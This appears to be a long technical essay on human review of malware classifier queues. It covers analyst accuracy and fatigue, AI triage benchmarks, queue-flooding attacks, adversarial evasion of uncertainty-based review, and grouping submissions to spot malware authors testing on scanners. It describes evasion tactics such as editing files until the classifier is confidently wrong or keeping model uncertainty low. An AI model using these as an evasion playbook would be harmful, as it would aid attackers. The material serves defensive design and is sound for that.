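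Such a simulation can't show how long a review takes or how accuracy changes towards the end of a shift. It also gives the reviewer the results of antivirus scans made months later, which an analyst would not have on the day. Malware that those scans miss is counted as harmless.

The simulation also makes mistakes at random, while a person who doesn't recognise a disguise will probably misjudge every file that uses it. Suppose ten reviewed files belong to one new malware family. A reviewer who misses 10% of malware at random labels about nine of them correctly, and the model can learn the family. An analyst who doesn't recognise the disguise labels all ten harmless, and Miller and colleagues' training procedure would give each wrong label ten times the usual weight. They left the comparison with actual reviewers to future work.

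In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six sets of alarms from the SOC's own records and let them use their normal tools. The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. They were right 19 times out of 24 on the two real attacks and 41 times out of 48 on the four false alarms. Both rates are worse than those of Miller and colleagues' fallible reviewer, even excluding the three unanswered cases. One team and six cases are too few to establish a general error rate, and a footnote in the paper casts some doubt on whether one of the false alarms was false. Still, an operator who plans on 90% accuracy should check that figure first.

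The analysts were much worse at explaining their decisions. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, an alarm was false because a firewall rule allowed traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts correctly called it false, but only one could give the reason. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition, or at least could not put their reasoning into words. Labels based on familiarity may be good for ordinary files but poor for unfamiliar attacks, where the classifier most needs good labels.

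Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. One of the weakest participants finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident. Many participants complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the list of company devices. A service could therefore improve its labels by showing analysts the relevant facts on screen. It would also assess analysts better by testing them on cases with known answers than by relying on seniority.

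In the redacted-email study, ten analysts each labelled 20 emails a day for eight working days, deciding whether an employee might be sending out confidential data. Each day's emails included 14 that the model scored as likely anomalies, three whose classification was uncertain, and three that the researchers picked at random. The researchers included so many high-scoring emails partly because finding anomalies might keep the analysts motivated.

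Five of the analysts labelled the same emails, and agreement among them tended to fall over the eight days. Fatigue may have been the cause, but the emails also changed daily, and the analysts got no feedback and could not confer, so the study can't separate the causes. The analysts' confidence tended to be lower, and varied more, on emails the model was uncertain about. Uncertainty sampling may therefore give people the cases they label least reliably. The tests of selection rules described earlier mostly supplied the correct label however difficult the file was, so they probably overstate what uncertainty sampling would achieve with real analysts.

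The model trained on the five analysts' combined labels did no better than the models trained on a single analyst's labels. For the analyst whose model did best, the model improved more on days when the analyst was more confident (a correlation of 0.83). For the other models, the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. With only ten people and eight days, these results justify recording analysts' confidence, but not yet weighting labels by it.

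Long-term fatigue is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from interviews. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of alarms were false positives and said the team still had to look at them.

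Most of those alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the detection rule works as written but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack that uses the same words. Analysts can dismiss such alarms only if they know the business. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that checking them all day causes burnout and makes analysts less responsive to real alarms. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards speed. The interviews do not measure how many errors result, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. They also note an earlier interview study in which practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem.

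Measuring disagreement between analysts takes little time. If a second analyst independently labels eight of the 80 files each day, the service uses two hours that could have gone to eight other files, and has about 240 double-labelled files after a month. Double-labelling everything would halve the number of files reviewed.

### What AI triage had changed by late 2026

By 2026, many SOCs were using AI for triage, the initial sorting of alerts by whether they need attention. The adoption figures come mostly from companies that sell such systems. In Prophet Security's survey of 250 IT and security professionals, 40% said they used AI in daily SOC work and another 56% were testing or evaluating it. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by another vendor, Dropzone AI, in which 39% had AI in full production. The two surveys found similar adoption but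 differed on the share of alerts left uninvestigated, the problem that AI is supposed to solve. Prophet Security's figure was 28% and Dropzone AI's was 55%. The SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied in 2025 did not use AI in its work, and none of the 12 analysts reported feeling safe using it.

The vendor Stellar Cyber also announced in August 2026 that its triage system had reached the same verdict as human analysts on 99.7% of 138,475 alerts. The announcement, published by Help Net Security as *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, describes the study as independent, but the study was based on reports that customers submitted after trying the product. The system closed 64% of the alerts as false positives and passed 15% to analysts as real threats.

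A system can agree with analysts and still miss attacks, because a real attack that both dismiss counts as a success. A system that perfectly copied the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study would have an agreement rate of 100% and miss about a fifth of the attacks. The announcement gives no breakdown of which side was right about the remaining 0.3%, some 415 alerts, or how many of them were attacks. It also omits whether analysts saw the system's verdict before giving their own, which could have raised the agreement rate.

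Tests with known answers are more informative. *SIR-Bench* (2026) ran an AI agent ten times on 794 alerts and averaged the results. The agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 real threats, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. *SIR-Bench* suggests that experienced analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of threats and reject 70–80% of false alarms, citing only "SOC operational data". The agent's results varied with the type of alert. For password-guessing attacks, it recognised 99.3% of threats but rejected only 61% of false alarms.

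Overall accuracy can hide missed attacks when attacks are rare. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.1% on a set of 35 alerts, dismissing all 30 false alarms but catching only four of the five attacks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also caught four attacks, but its overall accuracy was 88.6%. Five attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate, and on a larger set with 50 attacks, GPT-5 missed two and Claude missed none. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026), which compares five ways of organising an AI agent's investigation, still describes keeping both missed attacks and needless escalations low as an unsolved problem.

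If the *SIR-Bench* rates held for the 1,000 files in the invented service's review band, of which only ten were malicious, the agent would pass on about ten malicious files and 263 harmless ones. The analysts could review 29% of these, compared with 8% of the original band. That would be a large gain, although 96% of the files they reviewed would still be harmless. The estimate also assumes that attackers don't adapt their files to the agent.

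Analysts still need to check the files that AI triage dismisses. If the service let an AI system close 640 of the 1,000 band files, it could have analysts review eight of them at random each day. If they found no malicious files in 30 days, or 240 reviews, the service could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.25% of the closed files were malicious, which could still mean up to eight a day. A small random check will catch a system that fails badly, but it would take years of clean results to show that misses are very rare.

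### When someone floods the queue

An attacker can use up analysts' time by sending many files that score in the review band. The invented service normally reviews 80 of 1,000 such files a day, or 8%. If an attacker adds 1,000 more a day, the share falls to 4%. If 50 of the original files were altered malicious ones and analysts picked at random, they would see an average of two of these a day instead of four. Restoring the 8% would take 160 reviews, or 40 hours of analysts' time, a day. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) notes more generally that human operators' capacity grows at best in proportion to their number, while an attacker can produce bogus alerts far faster than anyone can examine them.

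The 4% figure assumes that the flood receives reviews in proportion to its share of the files. If the queue is ranked, the attacker's share of reviews depends on how its files rank. An attacker would use up every review with 80 files at the top of the ranking, but none with a thousand at the bottom. A service should therefore count how many reviews each source receives as well as how many files it sends.

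Flooding damages the training data more than the immediate decisions. In the invented service, 920 of the 1,000 ordinary band files already went unreviewed, and the flood raises that to 960. But half of the day's labels now describe files the attacker chose, so the analysts label only 40 of everyone else's files, down from 80.

Researchers have studied the same problem for security alerts. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who use feints to exhaust operators' attention, and compares adding human capacity with filtering and prioritising what operators see. *RADAMS* (2021) proposes a system that learns which categories of alert to make less noticeable. Either kind of filtering can hide a real attack. Dropping alerts during a flood, as *Adaptive Alert Throttling* proposes, can do the same. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection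 Systems* (2008) tries to reduce that risk by keeping alerts that fit the steps of a known kind of attack, but alerts from an attack that nobody has described can still be dropped.

For a file-scanning service, the main options are limits per source, grouping and reserved capacity. Suppose the service lets each account put at most five files a day into the queue. If the flood comes from ten accounts, only 50 of its files qualify, and analysts can still review 7.6% of the band. If it comes from 200 accounts, all 1,000 qualify and the limit has no effect. The limit can also harm honest software publishers. If one submits 40 installers on release day, the automatic default would handle 35 of them, which may mean blocking them. Limits by network address penalise people who share an address, such as the staff of a large office.

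Grouping works well when an attacker submits many variants of the same few files. If the 1,000 files are variants that fall into 20 groups, and analysts check one from each, they can review 7.8% of the resulting items. Grouping does little when the attacker makes the files substantially different from one another. It can also harm honest submitters whose files resemble the attacker's, for instance because they used the same tool to compress a program. Their files may inherit a "malicious" verdict without any analyst having looked at them.

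Reserving review capacity for one group of submitters protects that group at the expense of others. Suppose established customers normally supply 600 of the band files and newcomers supply 400. The service reserves 48 of its 80 reviews for customers and leaves 32 for newcomers, so analysts review 8% of each group's files. If 1,000 more files arrive from new accounts, the review rate stays at 8% for customers but falls to 2.3% for newcomers. Without the reservation, it would fall to 4% for everyone. The reservation fails if the attacker takes over customers' accounts.

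| Measure | Share reviewed during the flood | When it fails | Cost to honest submitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | Everyone gets half as many reviews |
| Five files per account | 7.6% with ten attacking accounts | The attacker has many accounts | Large publishers exceed the limit |
| Grouping | 7.8% with 20 groups | The files are all different | Similar harmless files share a wrong verdict |
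| Reserved capacity | 8% for customers, 2.3% for newcomers | The attacker controls customers' accounts | Newcomers get fewer reviews |

A service should start by removing exact copies, because this barely affects honest submitters. It can then limit submissions per source, while letting publishers register large releases in advance. Reserved capacity shifts the most harm onto people who have done nothing wrong, so a service should use it only during a flood.

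## Which adversarial examples reach the queue

The classifier's uncertainty about an altered file depends largely on when the attacker stops altering it. An attacker who expects analysts to check uncertain files has a reason to keep altering the file until the classifier is confidently wrong.

### Where the attacker stops

In the earlier cost calculation, it paid the invented service to review files with p between 0.03 and 0.70, and to block unreviewed files above 0.09. Suppose a piece of malware starts at p = 0.95, and each edit divides the odds that it is malicious, p/(1 − p), by three:

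| Edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.025 |

The second edit brings the file into the review band. The fifth takes it below 0.09, so the service will allow it unless an analyst happens to pick it. The sixth takes it out of the band.

Attackers often have reason to stop at five edits. Each edit takes work and can break the program, and someone who sees only "allowed" or "blocked" can't tell how far below the threshold the file is. But if the sixth edit is as easy as the fifth, an attacker may make it to be safe.

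Attack methods differ in whether they stop once the verdict changes. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the verdict. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and can stop at the first wrong verdict or use all its steps. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) write in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* that attackers mostly prefer to use all the steps because the wrong verdicts are more confident. When they applied this version to a single image and permitted larger and larger changes, the classifier's uncertainty peaked around the point where its verdict changed, then fell.

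They then tested whether uncertainty could pick out attacked images of handwritten digits. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked image above a random unattacked one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the iterative attack could change each pixel by up to 12% of its range, uncertainty from lack of data scored 0.93, but at 30% it scored only 0.60. Against DeepFool, which stops near the boundary, it still scored 0.91 at the higher limit. On small colour photographs, raising the limit from 2% to 4% didn't make the iterative attack harder to detect (the score rose from 0.82 to 0.89), possibly because 4% left the attack too little room to get far past the boundary.

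A classifier can be confident about a file unlike anything in its training data because its probability mostly reflects distance from the decision boundary. In a linear classifier, moving an input further from the boundary always increases confidence, even where the classifier had no training examples. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) calls the result "Confident Wrongness" and argues that a detector will often classify altered malware as harmless with more than 99% confidence. This claim describes the problem the paper's design addresses and is not a measured result.

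### Overlapping classes and missing data

A classifier may be uncertain about a file because harmless and malicious examples overlap. Administrators and intruders may use the same remote-control program, and if nothing in the file shows who sent it, more labelled examples won't help the classifier decide whether it is malicious. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels reduce it. It arises, for example, when a program is written in a new language that was absent from the training files.

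A single probability of 0.5 could come from either source. To tell the two sources apart, engineers can compare the predictions of an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points. They can also use Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation. In this method, one network scores the same input many times with different parts switched off at random.

Suppose T models give a file the probabilities p₁ to p_T, with an average of p̄, and H is the entropy formula from the section on selection rules:

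- *Predictive entropy* is H(p̄), the entropy of the average prediction. It is high whenever the average is near one half.
- *Mutual information* is H(p̄) minus the average of H(p₁) to H(p_T). It is high when the models are individually confident but contradict one another.

Four files scored by four models show the difference, with entropies in bits:

| File | The models' probabilities | Average | Predictive entropy | Average of the models' entropies | Mutual information |
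|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling based on the models' average prediction would rank A and B equally. Mutual information ranks B well above A, because a label for B would show which pair of models is right. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for making ensembles' probabilities more accurate, adjusts the two kinds of uncertainty separately for this reason. File C shows that a single model that disagrees with the others can be enough to flag a file.

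If file D is malicious, neither measure helps. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) explains why the problem is general. The average of the models' entropies can't be negative, so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. Attacks usually raise the probability of the wrong class, which lowers the entropy. An attacker who makes the *average* prediction very confident therefore also removes most of the disagreement between models, perhaps without knowing that anyone measures it. There may still be a lot of disagreement if the attacker fools only one of several models.

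### Experiments in which attacks looked uncertain

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four Bayesian neural networks to read handwritten digits. Such a network keeps a range of plausible values for its weights, so it can act as many slightly different models, and the researchers drew 100 of these for each prediction. They attacked the networks with a fast method that changes all the pixels in a single step. As the changes grew, accuracy dropped quickly, but predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of models that disagreed with the majority all rose. All three measures also rose when the researchers computed the attack on a separate, ordinary network.

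The networks reacted to attacked images much as they did to images with random noise, which suggests that the attack had pushed the images away from the training data. However, the attacker did not try to keep the uncertainty low, even though it knew the networks in the main experiment. Some of the networks were also confident about pure noise with no digit in it, so their uncertainty was an unreliable sign of unfamiliar data even without an attacker.

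Smith and Gal used a harder task, distinguishing photographs of cats from those of dogs. They scored each image 20 times with dropout and tried three attacks at two strengths. As in the digit experiment, the attacker knew the network but didn't target the uncertainty measure. Mutual information was useful against some attacks but close to guessing against others. Its AUC across the six combinations ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, with the highest value against the iterative attack at the lower strength.

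Predictive entropy did much worse. Its AUC against the same iterative attack was 0.07, meaning the attacked image had the lower entropy in about 93% of comparisons. A review queue ranked by entropy would have put most attacked images behind the ordinary ones. Smith and Gal attribute this to the fact that many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network, while the attacks produced confident predictions. Mutual information could still help because predictions from different versions of the network varied slightly more for attacked images than for ordinary ones.

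An AUC of 0.73 is also of limited use to a small analyst team, which can review only a small share of inputs. If the uncertainty scores of ordinary and attacked inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that sent the most uncertain 1% of ordinary inputs to review would send only about 7% of the attacked ones.

Smith and Gal argued that better uncertainty estimates would help. They mapped where a dropout network was confident and found "holes", regions where it gave confident answers about meaningless images. A small ensemble of dropout networks filled some of the holes. This is a good reason to try ensembles, but the evidence is a visual comparison using handwritten digits, and Smith and Gal left ensemble-based defences to future work.

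### Attacks that keep uncertainty low

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) searched for the smallest change to an input that would make a classifier more than 95% confident in the wrong answer without raising its uncertainty. Bayesian networks' uncertainty changes too abruptly for this search, so they ran it on a smoother substitute model and then tested the altered inputs on a Bayesian network. They used spam data and four pairs of image classes.

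The attack always succeeded on the substitute, though the confidence was often just under the target, at about 0.948. Keeping uncertainty low required only slightly larger changes to the inputs. On the spam data, the average change per feature was 0.008, compared with 0.006 for an attack optimized only for confidence. On images of the digits 3 and 8, the two figures were 0.030 and 0.029.

The Bayesian network was then confident about many of the inputs it got wrong, often with low uncertainty. On ordinary inputs, and on those from a well-known attack that ignored uncertainty, the network was, as usual, less certain when it was wrong. The attacker had never optimised against the Bayesian network, so hiding its details would not have been enough to protect it.

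These were small two-class tasks, and the attack changed the numbers that describe an email without having to produce a real email that matched them. A real spammer or malware writer has less freedom. The experiment still shows that the earlier encouraging results depended on the attacker's goal. The network also had low confidence in some of the altered inputs that it classified correctly, so failed attempts may reach the review queue even when successful ones don't.

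Later work has mostly supported this caution. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested attacks on predictive entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Some were meant to make digits look unfamiliar to the model, and others to make images from a different collection look familiar. Small changes to the inputs shifted the uncertainty considerably, but lowering it was harder than raising it. If the same is true of files, an attacker would find it easier to push inputs into the queue than to keep them out.

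Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, trained ensembles of ten image classifiers and attacked one member. A one-step attack raised the entropy of that member's predictions. An iterated attack lowered it below the level for ordinary images, yet the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction rose slightly. Measures of disagreement among the members detected the iterated attack best but did comparatively poorly on the one-step attack. The researchers warn that attackers could also limit how far the entropy moves. They expect an attack on the whole ensemble to give fairly similar results, since attacks often carry over between similar models.

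### What holds for malware

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on Android malware in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*. They gave each of four neural-network detectors six treatments for its probabilities, from leaving them unchanged to using dropout or an ensemble. They assessed the 24 resulting detectors with nine measures of uncertainty, on apps from new sources, apps from later dates and apps altered to evade detection.

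Uncertainty estimates helped somewhat with data from new sources and later dates, where a defender could trust verdicts whose uncertainty was below a chosen threshold. They did not help with evasion, and the attacks could make the uncertainty methods useless. This supports keeping a review band for concept drift but expecting much less from it against deliberate evasion.

Newer malware research tries to make confident errors harder to cause. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) classifies many randomly changed versions of a file's features, takes a vote and calculates a statistical bound on the vote's reliability. The method improved two types of detector's results on files with artificial noise and on programs with rewritten code. A close vote would be a sensible reason to send a file for review. But the guarantee covers only changes up to a certain size, and the paper leaves more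 complex real-world adversarial malware to future work.

### How many altered files analysts see

None of these experiments can tell an operator what share of altered files will score in its own review band. That depends on the band's edges and on the attackers. For the invented service, suppose the share is 30%, so that 60 of the 200 altered files score in the band each day, and that the classifier confidently allows the other 140. Analysts review 8% of the band, picked at random:

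- Altered files reviewed: 60 × 0.08 = 4.8, or about five a day
- Share of all altered files: 4.8 / 200 = 2.4%

Even if all 200 altered files scored in the band, analysts would see only 16 a day. Review on this scale does very little to stop altered files directly. It is more useful as a warning, because analysts would receive at least one altered file on more than 99% of days, though they would still have to recognise it.

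About 98,000 files a day score below the band, and the service allows them without review. If analysts checked 20 of these a day at random, they would find one of the 140 altered files among them about once in 35 days (20 × 140 / 98,000 = 0.029 a day). If these checks replaced 20 of the existing 80 reviews, analysts would see 1.2 fewer altered files a day from the band.

Random audits are more useful for estimating how many files the classifier misses, but even that takes a long time. At 20 audits a day, the service would check 7,300 files in a year and find about ten that were altered malware. From those ten, it could estimate only that it was missing between about 65 and 250 a day, but without audits it might assume that it was missing none.

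### Finding confident misses

Analysts can find far more if something other than the classifier's own score narrows the search. The table compares ways of spending 20 reviews a day:

| Files reviewed | Altered files found |
|---|---|
| Random files from the band | 1.2 a day |
| Random allowed files | One in 35 days |
| Random allowed files that few customers have | One in 7 days |
| Allowed files flagged by a good second model | 2.9 a day |
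| Allowed files flagged by a weak second model | One in 3.5 days |

The third row assumes that half of the 140 altered files are among 10,000 files that few customers have. Focusing audits on such a group finds more malware, but to produce an estimate for all files, the service must also sample the others and weight the results to account for the uneven sampling.

The good second model flags 60% of the 140 altered files and the weak one flags 5%. Both flag 0.5% of the harmless allowed files. The good model produces 84 correct alarms and about 489 false ones, so roughly one review in seven finds malware. Even with the weak model, a review is ten times as likely to find malware as a random audit, because the model flags altered files ten times as often as harmless ones.

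A second model has to make different mistakes from the first, and training another copy of the first isn't enough. Rawat and colleagues found that attacks computed on an ordinary network easily fooled their Bayesian networks too. A different type of model may help. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compared several types on network traffic. A decision tree's performance fell by 11.58% under one attack and 9.03% under another, while a method that compares each input with its nearest neighbours was less affected. The paper's own combination of models, which was also trained on attack examples, detected 87.55% of malicious traffic in one dataset and 91.24% in another under the first attack. These averages don't show whether the same inputs fooled several models at once, which an operator should check before relying on disagreement between models.

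Giving the second model different *features* is safer. If the first model uses a file's code, the second could use the file's behaviour in a sandbox or how it spreads among customers. An edit that disguises the code without changing what the program does leaves much of its behaviour unchanged, so the attacker has to evade both models. Malware that detects sandboxes may still do so.

The computing power required limits how widely a service can apply such a check. At five minutes per file, running all 98,000 allowed files in a sandbox would keep about 340 virtual machines busy around the clock. A random sample of 1,000 would need only four. The sample would contain about 1.4 altered files, and a sandbox with the good second model's error rates would flag 0.9 of them along with five harmless files. Analysts could review these roughly six files in an hour and a half and find an altered file on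 most days, a much better use of their time than 20 random audits.

Tuna and colleagues used less compute by training a small second model on the classifier's internal representation of each image. It reached an AUC of 0.98 on the heavily altered digits, compared with 0.60 for uncertainty. However, they trained it on images altered by the same attack, so a new attack could do better against it. An attacker who knew about the second model could also try to fool both models.

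Later relabelling takes almost no analyst time. The service can keep a fingerprint and the original score of every file it allows, then look up other companies' verdicts after a week and again after a month. If antivirus products detected half of the 140 altered files by then, the service would learn of 70 misses for each day of submissions, far more than any of the review schemes above would find. Those labels arrive after customers have received the files, and never arrive for a file that every product misses or that no other company has seen.

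Incident reports can reveal some of these remaining files. When a customer reports an infection, investigators can trace it to a file and check the score the classifier gave that file. Customers are more likely to report obvious malware, such as ransomware that demands payment, than spyware that stays hidden. Investigators can also use a confirmed file to find related files that the classifier allowed.

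The service can also use relabelling and incident reports to measure the share of altered files that score in the band, instead of assuming 30%. If investigators confirm 400 altered files in these ways and 120 of them originally scored in the band, the estimate is 30%. They should exclude files found only through band review, because all of those scored in the band and would overstate the queue's coverage.

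## Recognising an attack from what is in the queue

On an average day, the invented service's analysts would review about five altered files, and they could easily treat them as separate cases. If one person made all five, that connection is more useful than the five verdicts, because the service can use it to work out what else to look for. The classifier scores each file alone, so someone has to compare the files to find the connection.

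### Why totals mislead

Suppose an attacker submits 60 variants of one program and they all score in the review band, which normally receives 1,000 files a day. If ordinary files arrive independently at a steady average rate, the daily totals follow a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The 60 extra files raise the total by 1.9 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a day at least that busy about 11 times a year. Real traffic varies more than this, because people send fewer files at weekends and publishers release software in bursts.

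The same 60 files are easy to spot when software groups the band by similarity. In the earlier grouping example, an ordinary day's band held 20 groups of 20 near-copies and 600 files unlike any other, so a new group of 60 would be three times the size of the largest. Without grouping, analysts who picked 80 files at random would see four or five of the 60. If two or three people split the work, they might not notice that those files were related.

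Totals also cause false alarms. A new version of a popular program could add 300 files to the band, more than nine standard deviations, without any attack. Automatic detectors of concept drift have a similar weakness. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, point out that drift research has treated all changes in the data alike, whether or not an adversary caused them. They also argue that if a classifier accepts only a narrow range of inputs as legitimate, successful attacks have to resemble legitimate inputs, which makes them harder to detect. An operator therefore can't conclude that nobody is attacking just because a drift detector raises no alarm.

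### Investigating a group

A burst of unfamiliar files in the band can come from an attack, concept drift, a new harmless product or a fault in the model. Analysts should check for a fault first, because it takes minutes. If the service scores the same few thousand stored files every day and their scores suddenly change, the cause is the model or the software that extracts features, since the files are the same. After that, the investigation has six steps:

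1. Group near-duplicates, including files that the service blocked or allowed automatically.
2. Put each group in order of submission, and score all its files again with one version of the model. Otherwise a retraining halfway through could look like a change in the files.
3. Compare the sources, such as accounts, network addresses and the certificates used to sign the files.
4. Check whether the scores move steadily towards the decision boundary.
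5. Run several members in a sandbox to see whether they still do the same thing while their surface features change.
6. Search the allowed files for relatives.

In *Needles in a Haystack* (2015), Graziano, Canali and colleagues describe a method that covers most of these steps. They searched the records of Anubis, a public sandbox, for people testing malware they were still writing. They reduced 32 million submissions to about 122,000 by discarding bulk uploads, files that Symantec or VirusTotal had already seen, and compressed or encrypted programs. They then grouped files that scored above 70% on a similarity tool and had arrived within seven days of each other. The seven-day window moved forward one day at a time, so if file A resembled B and B resembled C, all three joined one group even when A and C were more than seven days apart. This produced 5,972 groups with an average of 4.5 files.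 Shorter windows found far fewer groups, and longer ones brought no benefit.

Chaining matters because an attacker who makes many small edits ends up with a file quite unlike the first. The following invented sequence uses the scores from the earlier example of an attacker who edits a file six times:

| Submitted | Account | Score | Similarity to previous file | Result if nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
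| 09:02 | A | 0.95 | – | Blocked |
| 09:20 | A | 0.86 | 92% | Blocked |
| 09:41 | A | 0.68 | 90% | Blocked |
| 10:15 | B | 0.41 | 88% | Blocked |
| 10:32 | B | 0.19 | 91% | Blocked |
| 10:58 | C | 0.07 | 85% | Allowed |
| 11:30 | C | 0.025 | 90% | Allowed |

Only the four middle files, from 0.68 to 0.07, score in the review band. If analysts review a random 8% of the band, they have a 28% chance of seeing at least one of them. Software therefore has to group the files, including those outside the band, because the sequence starts with blocked files and ends with allowed ones.

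Falling scores are good evidence of an attack only in a long sequence. If the order were random, the scores of seven files would fall steadily one time in 5,040, but those of four files would do so one time in 24. A service with dozens of small groups should expect to see the pattern by chance. A real attacker's scores may also rise now and then, especially if the attacker sees only verdicts and has to guess which edits help. A legitimate software developer whose program was wrongly blocked may also produce falling scores by changing it until it gets through.

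The files' behaviour usually separates these cases, because disguising a program's code leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, tested how well behaviour identifies later malware. They gave a language model sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious files and had it write detection rules based on what the files did. Without any updates, the rules caught an average of 94.2% of malware over the following months. They also flagged 1.6% of harmless files, 16 times the rate of an ordinary classifier in the same test. Shared behaviour is therefore more useful for linking files to a known malicious one than for judging a file malicious on its own.

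A change in behaviour between similar submissions can also be informative. In one of Graziano and colleagues' cases, someone submitted three nearly identical programs within 15 minutes, compiling each less than a minute before sending it. The first ran until the sandbox's time limit. The second had a new check for whether it was in a sandbox and stopped after five seconds. An analyst who looked only at the second report would have seen a program that did almost nothing.

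Comparing the sources of files can connect groups that similarity alone would keep separate. In another case, two small programs from one address in France seemed unremarkable. The same submitter sent six other files that week, which were too different to be grouped with the first two but turned out to be tests of the sandbox's defences. Graziano and colleagues used such links only to help people investigate, and kept them out of the automatic detector because one address or account can send unrelated files.

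The last step can find malicious files that never entered the queue because the service confidently allowed them. If the 30% share assumed earlier held for this attack, 60 variants in the band would imply another 140 of these, and analysts can search for them using a confirmed member of the group. But a similarity search that wrongly matched one allowed file in 10,000 would also return about 69 unrelated files from a week's traffic, so analysts should check a sample of the matches before the service blocks them all.

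By the end, the evidence usually favours one of the four explanations:

| Explanation | Groups and timing | Sources | Scores under one model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | One new group, with versions minutes or days apart | Often few accounts, or new ones | Fall from version to version | Malicious and largely unchanged, or suddenly absent |
| Concept drift | Many loosely related groups over weeks or months | Many | Shift slowly in many groups | Varied, both harmless and malicious |
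| New harmless product | One or a few groups, starting on a release date | One publisher, many customers | Similar throughout the group | Harmless and consistent with the product |
| Model fault | Unrelated files, starting with a software update | All at once | Stored files' scores change too | No common change |

The explanations can overlap. A new malware family is both an attack and a source of drift, and an attacker may submit files on the day a popular program is released. The table also describes an attacker who develops files in view of the service, whereas one who submits a finished file will produce no falling sequence.

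### What a group proves

Files that occur only once make grouping both necessary and difficult. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues studied program files on the computers of Norton antivirus customers who had agreed to share data. In 2015, about 89% of the files were on only one machine, up from 81% in 2012. Because some files spread later, the share seen only once was higher, at 94%, when a scanner had to judge them. A search for exact copies at that point would find no match for nearly all of the files.

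Harmless unique files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1, so being unique does not by itself make a file suspicious. Microsoft's .NET software often compiles a program separately for each machine, some publishers put a serial number in every copy, and an interrupted download leaves a fragment that matches nothing else. Some web-development tools produce thousands of unique program files on one computer. If a customer submitted them, they would form a large new group from one source in a short time, much like an attack. Analysts who know which tools do this can label such groups once and set them aside.

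Near-duplicate grouping is still worth doing for malware. Of the 800 malware families that Li, Roundy and colleagues examined, 31% spread only as singletons, and these families accounted for more than 80% of all singleton malware. Thousands of apparently unrelated files can therefore come from far fewer programs. Grouping fails when an intruder builds one file for one victim, because there is nothing to group it with.

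A tight group is good evidence that its files have a common origin, but that origin may be innocent or only partly shared. Two unrelated programs can look alike because their makers used the same installer, code library or compression tool. An expert inspected 157 of Graziano and colleagues' groups, picked at random, and found malware development in only 66, even though the researchers had already filtered out most ordinary submissions. Some of the other 91 may still have contained malware, such as variants that a victim or a researcher had collected.

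The person who submits a file may not be its author. Graziano and colleagues found that Anubis had received files from all 12 of the well-known hacking campaigns they checked, between one and 44 months before each campaign became public. In several cases, the first submitter was a large American university, probably because its researchers collected suspicious files automatically. A service can block a file based on what the file does, but before closing an account or accusing a customer it needs evidence about the person, such as a program that sends data back to the address from which it was submitted.

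### Malware authors who test on public scanners

Saul and colleagues write that malware developers often submit early versions to public tools such as VirusTotal and change them until nothing detects them. They cite a study by Graziano and colleagues, which supports the claim that developers submit early versions better than the claim that they change them until nothing detects them.

The researchers trained a classifier on the 157 inspected groups, using features such as the time between versions, the number of changed functions and the submitter's details. In cross-validation, it recognised 97.4% of the groups that showed malware development and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. It flagged 3,038 groups when applied to the full set, which covered six years. That is about ten a week, few enough for people to examine. The researchers checked 20 of these at random and found no mistakes, but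 the error rate could still be as high as about 14% given such a small sample.

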